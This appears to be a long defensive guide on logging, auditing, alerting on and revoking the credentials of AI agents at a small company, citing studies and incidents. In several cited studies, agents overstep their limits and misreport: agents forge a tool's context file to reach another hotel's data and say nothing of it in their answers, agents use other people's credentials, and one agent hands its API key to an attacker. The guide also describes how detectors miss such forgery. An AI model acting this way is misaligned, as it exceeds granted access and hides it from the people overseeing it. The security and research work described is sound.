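| Microsoft Entra sign-in logs | 30 days |
| HashiCorp Vault audit log | As long as the company keeps its files |

The figure for Entra is from Office 365 IT Pros' *Interpreting SignIn Audit Records for Service Principals* (2025). 1Password directs customers who need events older than 120 days to its audit log, so a company that connects a log system late can't fetch the whole year of events through the API.

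Pellworth should keep its login records for at least a year and copy them weekly from any service that deletes them sooner. The records are small and contain no secrets. Transcripts may contain customers' emails, bank statements and any password that a tool has printed, so 90 days would be a reasonable compromise for them, with a longer period for any session under investigation.

Secrets have to be removed before an entry reaches the log, because a leaked password can't be deleted from a log that no one can edit. LiteLLM, for example, believes that access tokens leaked from its gateway's logs. HashiCorp Vault has an option to record secrets unhashed, and it hashes the values of extra request headers only if configured to. A simple test is to run one login with a fake password and then search every log and transcript for it.

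### When logging fails

CB4A's strictest rule is that the broker issues no credentials while the log is unavailable. Otherwise, an attacker could disable the log and then use the agent's access unseen. Once auditing is on, HashiCorp Vault similarly doesn't respond to requests it can't record anywhere.

A full disk on the logging machine can stop every agent. If the log is available 99.9% of the time, the agents are stopped for almost nine hours a year. With two independent logs, either of which is enough, the expected downtime falls to about half a minute. That figure is optimistic, because the two logs may share a network or a power supply. According to HashiCorp, if one log neither accepts nor rejects an entry, Vault waits for it, and all requests hang even though the other log is working.

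Hartman expects such outages to create pressure for undocumented ways around the broker. The draft includes an emergency procedure for them. Two people authorize access, which expires after 30 minutes by default and must be reviewed afterwards. The procedure still writes to the log, so it helps when the part that decides whether to grant access has failed, but not when the log has failed.

Pellworth doesn't need the rule everywhere. The proxy in front of the payment processor should refuse requests it can't record, since a late refund does less harm than an untraceable one, but the research agent can keep reading the trade journal during an outage. 1Password's apps can't follow the rule strictly, because a record of a filled-in password may reach the server only after the agent has signed in.

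## Using login records to audit what an agent accessed

Pellworth uses its login records in two main ways. In a regular review, the company compares what each agent is allowed to access with what it used, and removes any access the agent didn't need. In a reconstruction, someone traces one agent's access over a day or a week, usually because something looked wrong.

### The regular review

Every three months, each agent's owner makes three lists.

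1. What the agent can reach now. This list should come from the vault's permissions and each service's settings, since the inventory may be out of date. In 1Password, a service account's overview page shows its vaults and permissions.
2. What the agent has used since the last review. 1Password's usage report covers the vault, and the services' own logs cover what happened after sign-in.
3. What the agent's tasks require.

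Any credential that isn't on the third list should be removed, even if the agent has used it. The agent may have found an old key and tried it without needing it. A credential for a yearly job is needed, even though it looks idle in most reviews.

For the research agent, a review might look like this.

| Credential | Uses in 90 days | Needed? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search key | 6,210 | Yes | Keep |
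| Trade-journal password | 64 | Yes | Keep |
| Password for its own mailbox | 90 | Yes | Keep |
| Market-data cookie | 0 | No, an employee now exports the prices | End the session, delete the cookie |
| Price-comparison login | 1 | No, the trial is over | Close the account at the site |
| Trade-fair catalog login | 0 | Yes, every February | Move out of the agent's vault until then |

If the owner moves the catalog login to a vault that the agent can't open, they don't have to replace the agent's 1Password service account. They should also change the catalog password if the agent has ever read it.

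The usage report can make it seem that an agent needs more credentials than it does. If a tool loads every entry in the vault when it starts, all of them appear equally used, and only the services' logs show where the agent signed in.

Some services can check for unused access automatically. According to AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer findings*, the company's tool lists roles, keys, passwords and permissions that nobody has used within a period the customer chooses. AWS charges for these findings, and for some of its services the tool can't identify which individual actions went unused. It could still show the developer whether the coding agent's role allows access to, say, a database service that the agent has never used.

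### Reconstructing one day

Few companies could do a full reconstruction. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which only 28% of organizations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person across all their systems. Pellworth has a better chance because it has few services and a separate vault account for each agent.

Suppose the office manager wants to know everything the bookkeeping agent did one Monday. The research agent has moved to its own mailbox, and the staff read the office mailbox through their own accounts, so only the bookkeeping agent should be signing in with the office password.

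1. List every release of a credential to the agent, from the vault's log.
2. List every sign-in with those credentials, from the services' logs. Convert all times to one time zone.
3. Match each sign-in to a release of the same credential shortly before it. Count each release only once.
4. Match each sign-in to the actions in that session, and each action to a task in the agent's transcript.
5. Explain everything left over: releases without a sign-in, sign-ins without a release, and actions without a task.

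| Service | Vault releases | Sign-ins | Unmatched sign-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail | 24 | 26 | 2 |
| Accounting software | 15 | 16 | 1 |
| Glaze supplier's website | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 43 | 3 |

The payment processor isn't in the table because the proxy adds its key to each request, so there is no sign-in. Instead, the manager compares the proxy's record of each request with the processor's.

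All 40 releases match a sign-in, which leaves three sign-ins to explain.

The vault released the mailbox password at 9:15:02. The mail service logged a sign-in at 9:15:04 that timed out, and a successful one from the same address five seconds later. The transcript contains a single tool call, but the mail tool's log shows two attempts, so the tool retried the sign-in itself. If the first attempt had failed because of a wrong password, the manager would have had to find out why the same password worked five seconds later.

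At 14:40 the accounting software opened a session, although the vault had not released a credential for it. The software's log shows the same token identifier for this session as for one that began at 14:05. The token was valid for an hour, the connection came from the office's IP address, and the manager had asked for another report at 14:38. The accounting tool had kept the token in memory and reused it. The same identifier from a different IP address would have suggested that the token was stolen.

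At 2:47 a.m., somebody signed in to the mailbox from a hosting company's IP address. The vault had last released the password the evening before. The agent has no transcript for that hour, and the computer it runs on was asleep. No employee was traveling, and Pellworth doesn't use that hosting company. No innocent explanation is left, so the manager has to treat the password as stolen and revoke it.

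The mail service's log shows that during this 11-minute session, the intruder created a rule that forwards messages containing the word "invoice" to an outside address. It doesn't show which messages the intruder opened.

The logs may never show who the intruder was. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) explains that when the intruder is an agent, the affected service sees its actions and addresses, but the agent's vendor holds the records that identify the account behind it. In the 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, the company was reconstructing the attack while OpenAI separately discovered unusual activity in the evaluation that had caused it.

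### Actions that don't fit the task

The other 42 sign-ins have an explanation, but some of the agent's actions in those sessions may still be unexplained. Suppose the agent made 58 changes in the accounting software, and 57 were for invoices the manager had asked it to enter. The remaining change shortened a supplier's payment terms from 30 days to 14.

*Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) sorts such actions into four categories: those the user directly instructed, those the agent derived from an ambiguous instruction, those the agent started on its own, and those whose origin the evidence does not settle. Here the transcript shows that the manager asked the agent to "tidy up" the supplier's record. The agent interpreted the request too broadly, and the manager changes the terms back.

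Matching also depends on the log identifying the right agent. In *The Stochastic Deputy*, Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026) tested agents that could work with several hotels' data but had been assigned to one. In 56 trials, a plausible request called for another hotel's figures, which the agents' tool gave them no way to get. Twelve agents got the figures anyway by forging the file the tool read to determine which hotel they were working for, and none of them mentioned this in their answers.

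The researchers' first detector looked for files in unexpected places and caught five of the 12 agents. It missed the other seven because they had edited the file they already had. When the researchers instead checked which hotel was in force at each call, they found all 12. At Pellworth, the corresponding check is to compare what a credential permitted when it was used with what it was supposed to permit.

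Some agents in the same experiment used a credential file from another trial, and the log attributed their calls to that trial. As a result, one agent appeared to have obeyed an attacker when it had not. Baig and colleagues identified the borrowed files by comparing times. They warn that most production logs would misattribute calls in the same way, because they identify the caller by the credential. The manager should therefore match times and addresses as well as names.

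One day may also be too short a period. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) includes a simulated credential theft spread over 25 sessions, only a few of which contain any part of the attack. A detector that correlated the full log found the theft. If Monday's reconstruction reveals a theft, the manager should extend the reconstruction back to the day the service issued the credential.

### What a shared login would have hidden

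Suppose the research agent still used the office mailbox, and on the same Monday the vault released the mailbox password to it 10 times. The agent signed in only nine times because the mail service was briefly down at 2:45. Together, the two agents would have 34 releases and 35 sign-ins for the mailbox.

Only one sign-in now seems unexplained. The manager finds that the retry accounts for it and stops looking. The intruder's sign-in at 2:47 looks like the research agent's because the vault released the password to that agent two minutes earlier. If the research agent uses a hosted browser whose address changes, the unfamiliar address is only weak evidence of an intruder.

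The research agent's transcript might still show that its sign-in failed. But *Auditable Agents* (2026) treats missing and detached logs as normal in real deployments, and without that transcript nobody could tell whose sign-in it was. Nor could anyone tell who made the forwarding rule, because the mail service would record it under the office address no matter who had made it.

### Alerts that suit agents

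The manager might not have looked at Monday's records for weeks. With an alert, she could have learned about the 2:47 sign-in the same night. The following six alerts suit agents because they rely on facts that are unusual for a program, regardless of what the agent says about itself.

| Alert | Example at Pellworth | Common false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| First use of a credential | The coding agent fetches a key it has never used | A new task |
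| Use outside a task | The bookkeeping agent signs in while it has no work | Somebody forgot to record the task |
| New network address | The mailbox password works from a hosting company | A new internet connection or hosted tool |
| Unusual volume or spending | The research agent runs 5,000 searches instead of 70 | One large but legitimate job |
| Use that never passed through the broker | The payment processor has a request that the proxy doesn't | A late log entry |
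| Use of a canary credential | Somebody tries a decoy key | An overeager agent or a secret scanner |

Hartman recommends the broker comparison because a broker's own log can't contain requests that bypassed the broker. Making the comparison amounts to doing part of the reconstruction continuously. It works best where every legitimate request has to go through the broker, as with Pellworth's payment-processor key.

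An alert for credential use outside a task should also compare the credential's owner with the person who gave the task, because a login with the wrong person's credential can otherwise look normal in the record, with a valid password and a known agent. In *Whose Credential Is It?*, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents a memory that lacked their user's own login and presented someone else's as the user's. The agents used it in 80% to 94% of runs and changed the other person's account in up to 43%. This was a stress test, and agents rarely misused logins from an ordinary mixed store.

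Naming the owner beside each credential cut misuse from 92 to 1 of 305 paired runs. The labels take little effort to add, but So and colleagues found that each model completed three to five fewer tasks with them. When a label was wrong, most of the misuse returned.

Larger companies can buy some of these alerts. Microsoft flags agents in Entra that sign in unusually often, use unfamiliar resources, or try to access resources they aren't authorized to use. It calculates these alerts offline, after the activity, so an agent could finish a harmful task before anyone is alerted.

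### Why a 1% error rate is too high

Suppose a company's agents log in 10,000 times a day and an alert rule wrongly flags 1% of ordinary logins. That makes about 100 false alarms a day. If a thief logs in once and the rule flags it, staff have 101 alerts to check, only one of them real. At ten minutes each, checking them all takes almost 17 hours.

Adding more alerts increases the number of logins that trigger a false alarm. If six alerts each misfire independently on 1% of logins, then 1 − 0.99⁶, or 5.9%, of logins trigger at least one false alarm. At 10,000 logins a day, that is about 585 logins.

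The company could limit its investigations to logins that trigger both alerts. If the alerts misfire independently, false alarms drop to one a day (10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01). But if each alert independently catches 80% of thefts, only 64% of thefts trigger both. It is also doubtful that the alerts misfire independently, since a new task can easily cause both a first use and a jump in volume.

Real systems can have error rates well above 1%. *Explainable Adaptive Zero Trust Framework for AWS with Adversarial Robustness Evaluation* (2026) reports a false-alarm rate of 6.7%, which adjustments reduced to 4.1%. At 10,000 logins a day, those rates would mean 670 and 410 false alarms. Automated software pipelines caused 31% of the false alarms because they make requests much faster than people. One adjustment was to score pipelines separately, and agents also need separate scoring.

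Pellworth's problem is smaller. If its three agents log in a combined 130 times a day, a 1% false-alarm rate means about nine false alarms a week, which the manager and the developer can handle.

### Why baselines for agents are unstable

Many alerts compare today's activity with a baseline, a record of what is normal. This works for a nightly payroll job but less well for an agent, which can do the same task differently from one day to the next.

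In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave six models 19 tasks and ran each task 10 times. The sequence of tools scored 0.87 for consistency between runs, where 1 means identical, but the details passed to those tools, such as search terms and dates, scored 0.69. When requests were vague, the score for details fell to 0.52. The models were older, from GPT-4o to Claude Sonnet 4, and the tools were simulated, so current agents may be steadier.

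The differences in detail had no clear effect on whether an agent completed the task correctly. Much of the variation that a baseline would flag is therefore harmless and would cause false alerts. A baseline of which services an agent uses, and roughly in what order, should cause fewer of them than a baseline of which records it opens.

Other changes come from outside the agent, such as when the manager asks for something new, a service failure causes a burst of retries, or the vendor updates the model. Hartman also lists the learning period as a remaining risk for new deployments. If an intruder is already active during that period, the system learns to treat the intruder's activity as normal.

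Pellworth should therefore rely mainly on fixed rules, such as a list of permitted addresses and a daily spending limit for each key. These rules also cause false alarms, but somebody can read the rule and see what triggered the alarm.

### Canary credentials

A canary credential is a decoy with no legitimate use, so in theory any use of it means trouble. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) tested this by having small language models attack a mock service that leaked a working key on a debugging page.

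In both sessions with decoys placed elsewhere on the service, the model took the real key and exported the protected records in six requests, without touching a decoy.

Ghifiardi then put a canary key where the real one had been. In 19 of 20 sessions, the model used it and the system cut the model off. In the remaining session, the model tried an unrecognized credential instead. The model exported records in none of these sessions, compared with all 20 when the real key was there. But removing the leaked key without adding a canary also stopped every export, so all the canary added was a way to identify the attacker.

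In another run, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but used a canary (decoy) key it had found instead, and lost its access. Ghifiardi used only small models and one mock service, so the results may not carry over to stronger agents. Still, the false alarm undermines the idea that honest users never touch a decoy. Ghifiardi recommends a response that is easy to undo, such as a 15-minute block.

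Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, give a formula for how often a canary catches a thief who picks one credential at random. With *m* real credentials, *k* canaries and a probability *β* that the detector misses a canary when somebody uses it, the chance of detection is

*k* / (*m* + *k*) × (1 − *β*)

Suppose the research agent's vault holds four real credentials and two canaries, and the detector catches every use of a canary. A thief who tries one credential at random has a 2/6, or 33%, chance of being detected. The chance rises to 60% if the thief tries two different credentials, and to 100% if the thief tries all six. These figures don't hold if the thief can tell which credentials are real, for instance by seeing which ones the agent's tools use.

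Pellworth could put a decoy key in the old test configuration where the developer found the payment-processor key, since an intruder would probably look there. A key from a closed test account would work, provided the processor reports failed attempts and the alert reaches a person. Hartman wants any access to a decoy to end the agent's session immediately. That makes sense for the bookkeeping agent, which can move money, but Ghifiardi's short block is enough for the research agent.

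### How METR missed a stolen key

In March 2026, someone stole a key from METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities and risks of AI models. In a report published that August, METR (2026) was unusually frank about why nobody noticed.

A METR researcher was running agents on a personal server rented from Amazon. The researcher had no access to METR's sensitive data, but the server held an API key for METR's account for public models. The server was deliberately reachable from the internet, behind a Google login. An AI had written the app that controlled the agents, with little human review, and a flaw in the app silently turned the login off, so anyone could open the app for several days.

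METR suspects that the attacker searched lists of newly registered websites for names that suggested AI agents. The attacker then asked one of the agents for its API key, and the agent revealed it. The attacker also added an SSH key to the server as a way back in, and used the stolen API key for three weeks. This usage would have cost about $600,000, but the AI company had given METR the credits for free.

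METR gives three reasons for missing it:

- Its evaluations normally use huge amounts of model output, and staff were accustomed to strange errors about usage limits, many of which meant nothing.
- Its internal dashboard didn't show requests blocked by those limits to all users.
- Nobody was paying for the credits, so no bill or budget set a ceiling, and METR had no way to put a spending limit on the key.

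Once staff realized that the usage didn't belong to any evaluation, they traced it to the server. METR revoked the researcher's access, shut down the server and replaced every credential on it. It also wiped the researcher's laptop and informed the AI company. An outside security firm confirmed the findings, and METR found no sign that the attacker had gone beyond the one API key.

Afterwards, METR tightened its rules on putting its credentials on outside machines and began reviewing apps before researchers make them public. It added spending alerts to keys where possible, reduced meaningless alerts, and began monitoring API keys for unusual use. It also hired a security lead and shortened the lifetime of its credentials.

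The six alerts would have had mixed results.

| Alert | Would it have caught the theft? |
|---|---|
| First use of a credential | Probably not, since the researcher's agents were already using the key |
| Use outside a task | Yes, if somebody had compared usage with a list of evaluations |
| New network address | Probably, if the AI company's log included addresses |
| Unusual volume or spending | Only with a limit specific to that key |
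| Use that never passed through the broker | Yes, if all legitimate use had gone through a broker |
| Canary credential | Probably not, since the attacker asked an agent for the key it was using |

METR eventually found the theft by comparing usage with tasks, but it took three weeks. A daily comparison could have found it within a day or two. An address rule might have raised an alert even earlier, when the researcher first used the key from a personal server, but it would have produced many false alarms if researchers often worked from their own machines.

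A volume alert based on past usage would have had the same trouble as METR's staff, because heavy use was normal. For a small company with steady bills, the same alert would be easy to set but might come too late. Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* describes three developers in Mexico whose stolen key ran up the larger bill in two days. The thief ran up their usual monthly bill about every six minutes, and a daily email would have arrived after roughly $41,000 in charges. Pellworth should set a hard limit on its search key, so that the service refuses further requests without waiting for somebody to read an alert.

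### How well detection works

Nobody seems to have measured how well login records alone reveal credential misuse by AI agents. The closest evidence comes from fuller records of what agents did.

In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026) had a language model examine the recorded messages, reasoning and tool calls from 81 harmful agent runs and 68 safe ones. When the model checked every action, it flagged 81.5% of the harmful runs and 11.8% of the safe ones. A cheaper version, which checked only the actions that simple rules selected, flagged 72.8% of the harmful runs and 5.9% of the safe ones.

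Harmful runs made up more than half of that test, but they should be much rarer in ordinary use. If 10 of 10,000 runs were harmful, the cheaper version would catch about seven and raise 589 false alarms, so only about 1 alert in 80 would flag a harmful run. Login records contain less information than these traces, so alerts based on them would probably do worse unless they relied on something as distinctive as a canary.

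Zhang and colleagues also found that gaps in the records caused some of the misses. In two runs, the record contained only the number of the button the agent had clicked, so the rules couldn't determine what the button did.

In *Towards Improved Anomaly Detection for Cloud Cybersecurity via Graph Neural Networks*, Nandan and Brautbar (2026) scored events in ordinary AWS logs for the security company CrowdStrike. They examined only the events their system flagged, so they couldn't estimate how many attacks it missed.

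Chauhan and Revankar tested several ways to detect agents leaking credentials and found false-alarm rates from 1.5% to 18%. The best method needs access to the model's internal calculations, which customers of a hosted model don't have. The study also left out credentials passed in tool calls, the usual way for an agent to log in.

### What login records can't show

A login record shows when a session began, but many services don't log what somebody reads during it. After the 2:47 sign-in, Pellworth has to assume that the intruder read every message in the office mailbox, including old ones that contain customers' addresses or passwords.

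A company needs records of individual requests to rule out access to particular data. In May 2026, METR accidentally exposed a database query tool with a bug that could reveal unpublished data. Attackers had probed the tool, but METR concluded from the evidence that they hadn't found the bug. A list of sign-ins could not have supported that conclusion, and METR has since extended its logging of database queries.

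Login records also don't show what an agent kept. The bookkeeping agent may have saved a customer's bank details in its memory files or copied them into a report, and closing its session doesn't delete either copy. The manager can search the transcript and the files the agent wrote, but a program the agent started may have left copies elsewhere.

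## Revoking credentials after a leak or when an agent is retired

The intruder who signed in to Pellworth's office mailbox at 2:47 a.m. on Monday still has the password, and the forwarding rule is still sending out messages about invoices. Suppose the office manager finds the sign-in at 9:00 a.m. on Tuesday. She knows somebody stole the password, but not how. It could have come from the bookkeeping agent's context, a log or the Mac the agent runs on, so she has to assume the intruder has everything else the agent could read.

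### The order of work after a leak

She uses a different computer, since anything she types on the agent's Mac may reach the intruder too.

1. Stop the agent. She pauses its scheduled jobs and takes the Mac off the network, but leaves it switched on because a shutdown erases its memory. The intruder can still use the copied password from anywhere.

2. Keep the logs and an image of the machine. She exports the agent's transcripts and the logs of the vault and the services, and saves a screenshot of each credential's settings page, which may show who created it and when. These take minutes. A full copy of the disk can take hours, so step 3 shouldn't wait for it. If money is leaving the company, step 3 comes first.

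3. Revoke the credential at the service that issued it. The mailbox password has to change at the mail service. She also revokes the agent's vault token, which according to 1Password cuts off its access to the vaults immediately. If the intruder has that token and it stays active, they can fetch each new password as soon as she saves it.

4. End live sessions. She signs every device out of the mailbox and withdraws the agent's approval at the accounting software.

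5. Replace everything else within reach. That includes accounts whose reset links go to the office mailbox. The mailbox has to be secure first, or the intruder could reset the other passwords again.

6. Look for access that the intruder or the agent created. She deletes the forwarding rule, then checks every service for new keys, users, connected apps and recovery addresses.

7. Restore the agent with narrower scope. In 1Password this requires a new service account.

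The fifth step matters even when only one credential shows signs of misuse. Attackers harvested more credentials in 52.2% of the intrusions that began with valid accounts, according to Microsoft figures in Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026).

In mid-May 2026, someone used secrets stolen from Microsoft's automated GitHub jobs to publish malicious packages. TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos* reports, citing outside security researchers, that Microsoft seems never to have replaced those secrets and that the same attacker apparently used them again to compromise 73 repositories. After the second attack, Microsoft and the security firm Cloudsmith advised anyone who had installed or built the affected code to replace their GitHub tokens, SSH keys, pipeline secrets and cloud credentials, according to Expert Insights' *Worm Hijacked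 Dozens of Microsoft’s GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials*.

In the sixth step, the manager should sort each service's list of credentials by creation date and compare it with the inventory, because credential names can be misleading. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes suspected North Korean attackers who created GitHub tokens and named them after Microsoft Copilot so that they would blend in.

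A cloud account can give a trusted outside service access without issuing it a key. In one attack described in Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report*, intruders went from a developer's environment to full control of a company's cloud in under 72 hours by abusing the trust between the cloud platform and a service that runs automated jobs. After a leak from the coding agent, the developer should therefore check both which keys Pellworth's cloud account accepts and which outside jobs it trusts.

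A leak can also happen at a supplier. In October 2026 ConnectWise, a software company, reported unauthorized access to credentials for its cloud backup application. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains* reports that hackers then used such credentials to try to enter its customers' Microsoft 365 systems. A customer in that position can withdraw the application's access without waiting for the supplier. ConnectWise planned to bring its partners back in phases after testing. Pellworth could similarly give the restored agent read-only access for its first week.

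### Why deleting a secret doesn't revoke it

Deleting a copy of a key from Pellworth's vault or files does not revoke the key, because the service checks each key against its own record.

Deleting a leaked credential may not remove the copy. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026), an article by the secret-scanning vendor GitGuardian, describes a test in which an attack agent searched a simulated repository with nine planted credentials. The agent found eight of them in every run in which it investigated, including a cloud key that somebody had removed in the next commit. Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) reports GitHub's advice that cleaning the history can help, but the decisive step is to invalidate the credential.

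Changing a password updates it at the service, but the service normally checks it only at sign-in. After that, the browser uses a session cookie and a connected app uses a token. Some services cancel both when the password changes, while others leave them valid. A single session can be enough for an intruder to reach several systems. In a phishing case that Microsoft (2026) described in September, the attacker got past the second-factor check once, then opened the company's identity portals and more applications.

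| What the manager does | What it stops | What may keep working |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes a vault entry | New fetches of that entry | The credential, and every copy of it |
| Changes a password | New sign-ins with the old password | Open sessions, tokens, API keys and forwarding rules |
| Ends all sessions | Copied session cookies | The password, tokens and API keys |
| Withdraws an app's approval | New access tokens for the app | An access token already issued, until it expires |
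| Revokes an API key | That key | Other keys that somebody created with it |
| Closes the agent's vault account | Everything the agent fetches from the vault | Secrets it fetched earlier |

The fourth row surprises people because some services check only a token's signature and expiry time, not whether the approval is still valid. The accounting software's tokens last an hour, so the manager may have to wait that long to be sure a token no longer works.

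The best test is to try the old credential, from a clean machine, and see the service refuse it.

### How fast attackers use what they find

Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (November 5, 2026) described attackers whose AI agents searched GitHub for application secrets and then used those secrets inside the victims' systems. In one case, the agent began taking data from the victim's cloud store of secrets five minutes after starting its search. Help Net Security reports that when a batch of requests failed, the agent had a working version about 28 seconds later.

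Infobae notes that this was one observed case, not an average. The five minutes are also counted from the start of the search, not from the leak. The case shows that theft can follow discovery within minutes, but not how long an owner has to react after a new leak, because the secret may have been public for a day or a year before anyone looked.

Other reports cover different parts of an attack, so their times aren't directly comparable. The FBI said that some intrusions with the same tool took under three hours from initial targeting to privileged access. Infosecurity Magazine's *CyberStrikeAI Used to Compromise ISP and Access Customer Data* reports that attackers queried an internet provider's customer records seven minutes after the first detected activity. Microsoft believes AI assisted parts of that operation but found no proof that the operation ran without people.

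Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in September, describes credential harvesting on a larger scale. According to Help Net Security's report on it, *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026), one attacker used an AI coding chatbot and a set of agents to plan, build and run a campaign in less than six hours, compromising thousands of other organizations' credentials. Google also found a server whose operators managed more than 23,800 harvested secrets and checked in real time which ones worked. Being one among thousands is therefore unlikely to keep a small company's stolen key from being used.

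At the time, Google had not seen attackers run an entire operation autonomously. By November, it had seen them fully automate both the discovery and exploitation of software flaws.

### The arithmetic of exposure

If Pellworth replaces a key every 90 days and somebody steals it at a random moment, the key has 45 days left on average, compared with 7.5 minutes for a 15-minute token.

Those averages assume that nobody notices the theft. Otherwise the credential stops working when it expires or when somebody revokes it, whichever comes first. Let *T* be the credential's lifetime and *a* the time needed to detect the theft and revoke the credential. If *a* is shorter than *T*, the average exposure is

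*a* − *a*² / (2*T*)

and if *a* is longer, it is *T*/2.

| Detection plus revocation | Key that never expires | 90-day key | 15-minute token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour | 7.5 minutes |
| 1 day | 1 day | 23.9 hours | 7.5 minutes |
| 3 weeks, about what METR needed | 21 days | 18.6 days | 7.5 minutes |
| 5 months | 150 days | 45 days | 7.5 minutes |

Replacing keys every quarter helps with thefts that go unnoticed for months, but does almost nothing about a theft that somebody notices within a day. Even when a theft goes unnoticed, replacement helps only if the thief has lost the access they used to get the first key. An intruder who still controls the machine can copy the new key. Likewise, an intruder who controls the agent can keep requesting new tokens until somebody stops it.

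Whether 7.5 minutes is short enough depends on the kind of damage. Google's incident responders have seen thieves run up bills of more than $100,000 in a day on victims' cloud and AI accounts, and up to $1 million in the worst cases before anyone stopped them. At $100,000 a day, 7.5 minutes of misuse costs about $520, so a short-lived token prevents nearly all the loss.

Stolen data is different because the thief needs to copy it only once. If somebody steals a 15-minute token at a random moment, there is a 53% chance (8/15) that it has at least seven minutes left, which was long enough to reach the internet provider's customer records. The chance that it has at least five minutes left, as in Microsoft's case, is 67%. Narrowing the token's scope would help more here than shortening its lifetime, because a token that can't read customer records can't expose them, however long it lasts.

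Limiting token lifetimes also doesn't help when the agent itself, rather than an attacker, is at fault. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) describes an accounting agent that got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 expensive calls in less than an hour. An agent like that would renew its token, so it needs a spending limit and somebody who can switch it off.

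### What the choice of account costs on the day

After one agent is compromised, the manager would have to replace all 12 credentials if the agents share a vault, but only four or five if they use separate vaults.

If each replacement takes 15 minutes, one person needs three hours for 12 credentials and 75 minutes for five. Credentials stay usable until they are replaced, for an average of about 98 minutes in the first case and 45 in the second. With the shared vault, Pellworth also has to revoke the vault key, which would stop all three agents because they all depend on it.

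By Tuesday, the list of credentials to revoke for the bookkeeping agent is even shorter, because the seed for the bank's login codes is only on the manager's phone and the payment-processor key is in the proxy. The password-reset links sent to the mailbox add back some of the work.

Credentials that give access to other credentials should be revoked first, which here means the vault token and the mailbox login. Credentials that can move money come next, followed by those that give access to customer data. The trade journal login can wait until the afternoon.

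### Replacing a credential without an outage

A routine replacement doesn't have to interrupt anything if the old and new credentials are both valid for a short time.

1. List every place that uses the old credential, from the inventory and the service's record of recent use.
2. Create the new one and leave the old one active.
3. Put the new one in each place and test it.
4. Watch the old one's last-use time. If it changes after the switch, a program is still using the old credential, or a thief is.
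5. Revoke the old one, and confirm that the service rejects it.

1Password's service accounts support this by letting administrators choose when the existing token expires as they rotate it. An hour is plenty for the search tool, which runs on one machine. 1Password advises noting where the token is used before rotating it, which makes it easier to choose a sensible expiry time.

The overlap slightly extends the time a thief can use a stolen key. A key that Pellworth replaces every 90 days with a seven-day overlap works for 97 days, so a thief who steals it at a random point in that period can use it for 48.5 days on average, instead of 45 without the overlap. Forgetting to end the overlap is much worse, because the company then has two working keys and thinks it has one. The old key needs an expiry date, set at the service on the day of the change.

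An account normally accepts only one password at a time, so the old and new passwords can't overlap. Pellworth can change the mailbox password at a quiet hour and accept a few minutes of failed sign-ins. For a database that can't stop, the developer can keep two logins and alternate between them, changing the password of whichever one is idle.

After a leak, the old and new credentials should never be valid at the same time, because the thief could keep using the old one during the overlap. The agent stays offline until its new credential works.

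### Retiring an agent

A retired agent's credentials are easy to forget because nothing breaks when they stay active. The hacking group Midnight Blizzard used an unused, deprecated OAuth application in its breach of Microsoft's email. According to the security vendor Astrix Security, the application still had full access to the mail system. *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* gives a brief, secondhand account of a more recent attack, which started with an unused cloud key and compromised about 10 cloud accounts in 44 hours before anyone detected it. In both cases, the owner could have removed the access without disrupting anything.

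Suppose Pellworth retires the research agent next summer. The office manager works down this list.

| Item | What to do | At Pellworth |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Name one person who finishes the list and answers for anything left over | The office manager |
| Scheduled jobs | Delete them, including any that run at outside services | The daily price search |
| Tokens and accounts the agent created | Close them at each service, using the service's own list | Free sign-ups at price-comparison sites |
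| Accounts and keys the company gave it | Revoke its own keys, change passwords that others still use | The search key, the trade-journal password |
| Approvals and trusted connections | Withdraw them at the service | Apps connected to its mailbox |
| Vault account | Revoke the token, delete the account, empty the intake vault | `research-agent` |
| Copies in backups | Check that the services reject the old secrets | Disk backups with the agent's files and browser profile |
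| Mailbox | Close it last | The research agent's own address |

The manager stops the jobs first because a running job may create new tokens while she is revoking the old ones. She closes the mailbox last because she may need its reset links to get into forgotten accounts. Nobody should reuse the address for a new employee or agent, who would then receive those links.

The agent's own vault isn't a complete list of the credentials it had. At an earlier review, Pellworth moved the trade-fair catalog login into a different vault because the agent needs it only in February. If Pellworth retired the agent in summer and revoked only the logins in its vault, or only those used in the last 90 days, it would miss the catalog login.

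Revoking credentials is safer than just wiping the machine because backups may still contain them. Pellworth can't easily remove one file from a year of backups, but a revoked token in a backup is harmless. Restoring a backup could also restart the agent's old jobs, but with revoked credentials they would fail at the first sign-in.

If the owner leaves the company before the agent is retired, the handover should happen on the owner's last day. Under 1Password's default settings, only owners and administrators of the company's account can create and manage service accounts. An employee given that right can manage only their own. Pellworth needs at least two administrators, or one person's vacation could delay a revocation by a week.

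### A rehearsal with a clock

Synergetic Solutions' *The Credential That Should Have Expired* (2026) is a practice script for an invented hotel-booking company whose support agent has changed records for 19 customers. The team spends its first hour on theories about a trick, a bug and a model update. Then the access log shows that somebody else used the agent's credential at 1:10 a.m. to export guest records for every hotel. Nobody goes to revoke the credential until 75 minutes have passed, and whoever does finds two with the same name. The second came from the account of a contractor who had left in the spring.

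By then it is 9:30, more than eight hours after the export. A consultancy that runs such exercises wrote the story as fiction, so it is not evidence of how often this happens. It is still a good model because the delays come from ordinary gaps, such as a key that nobody had put on the rotation list.

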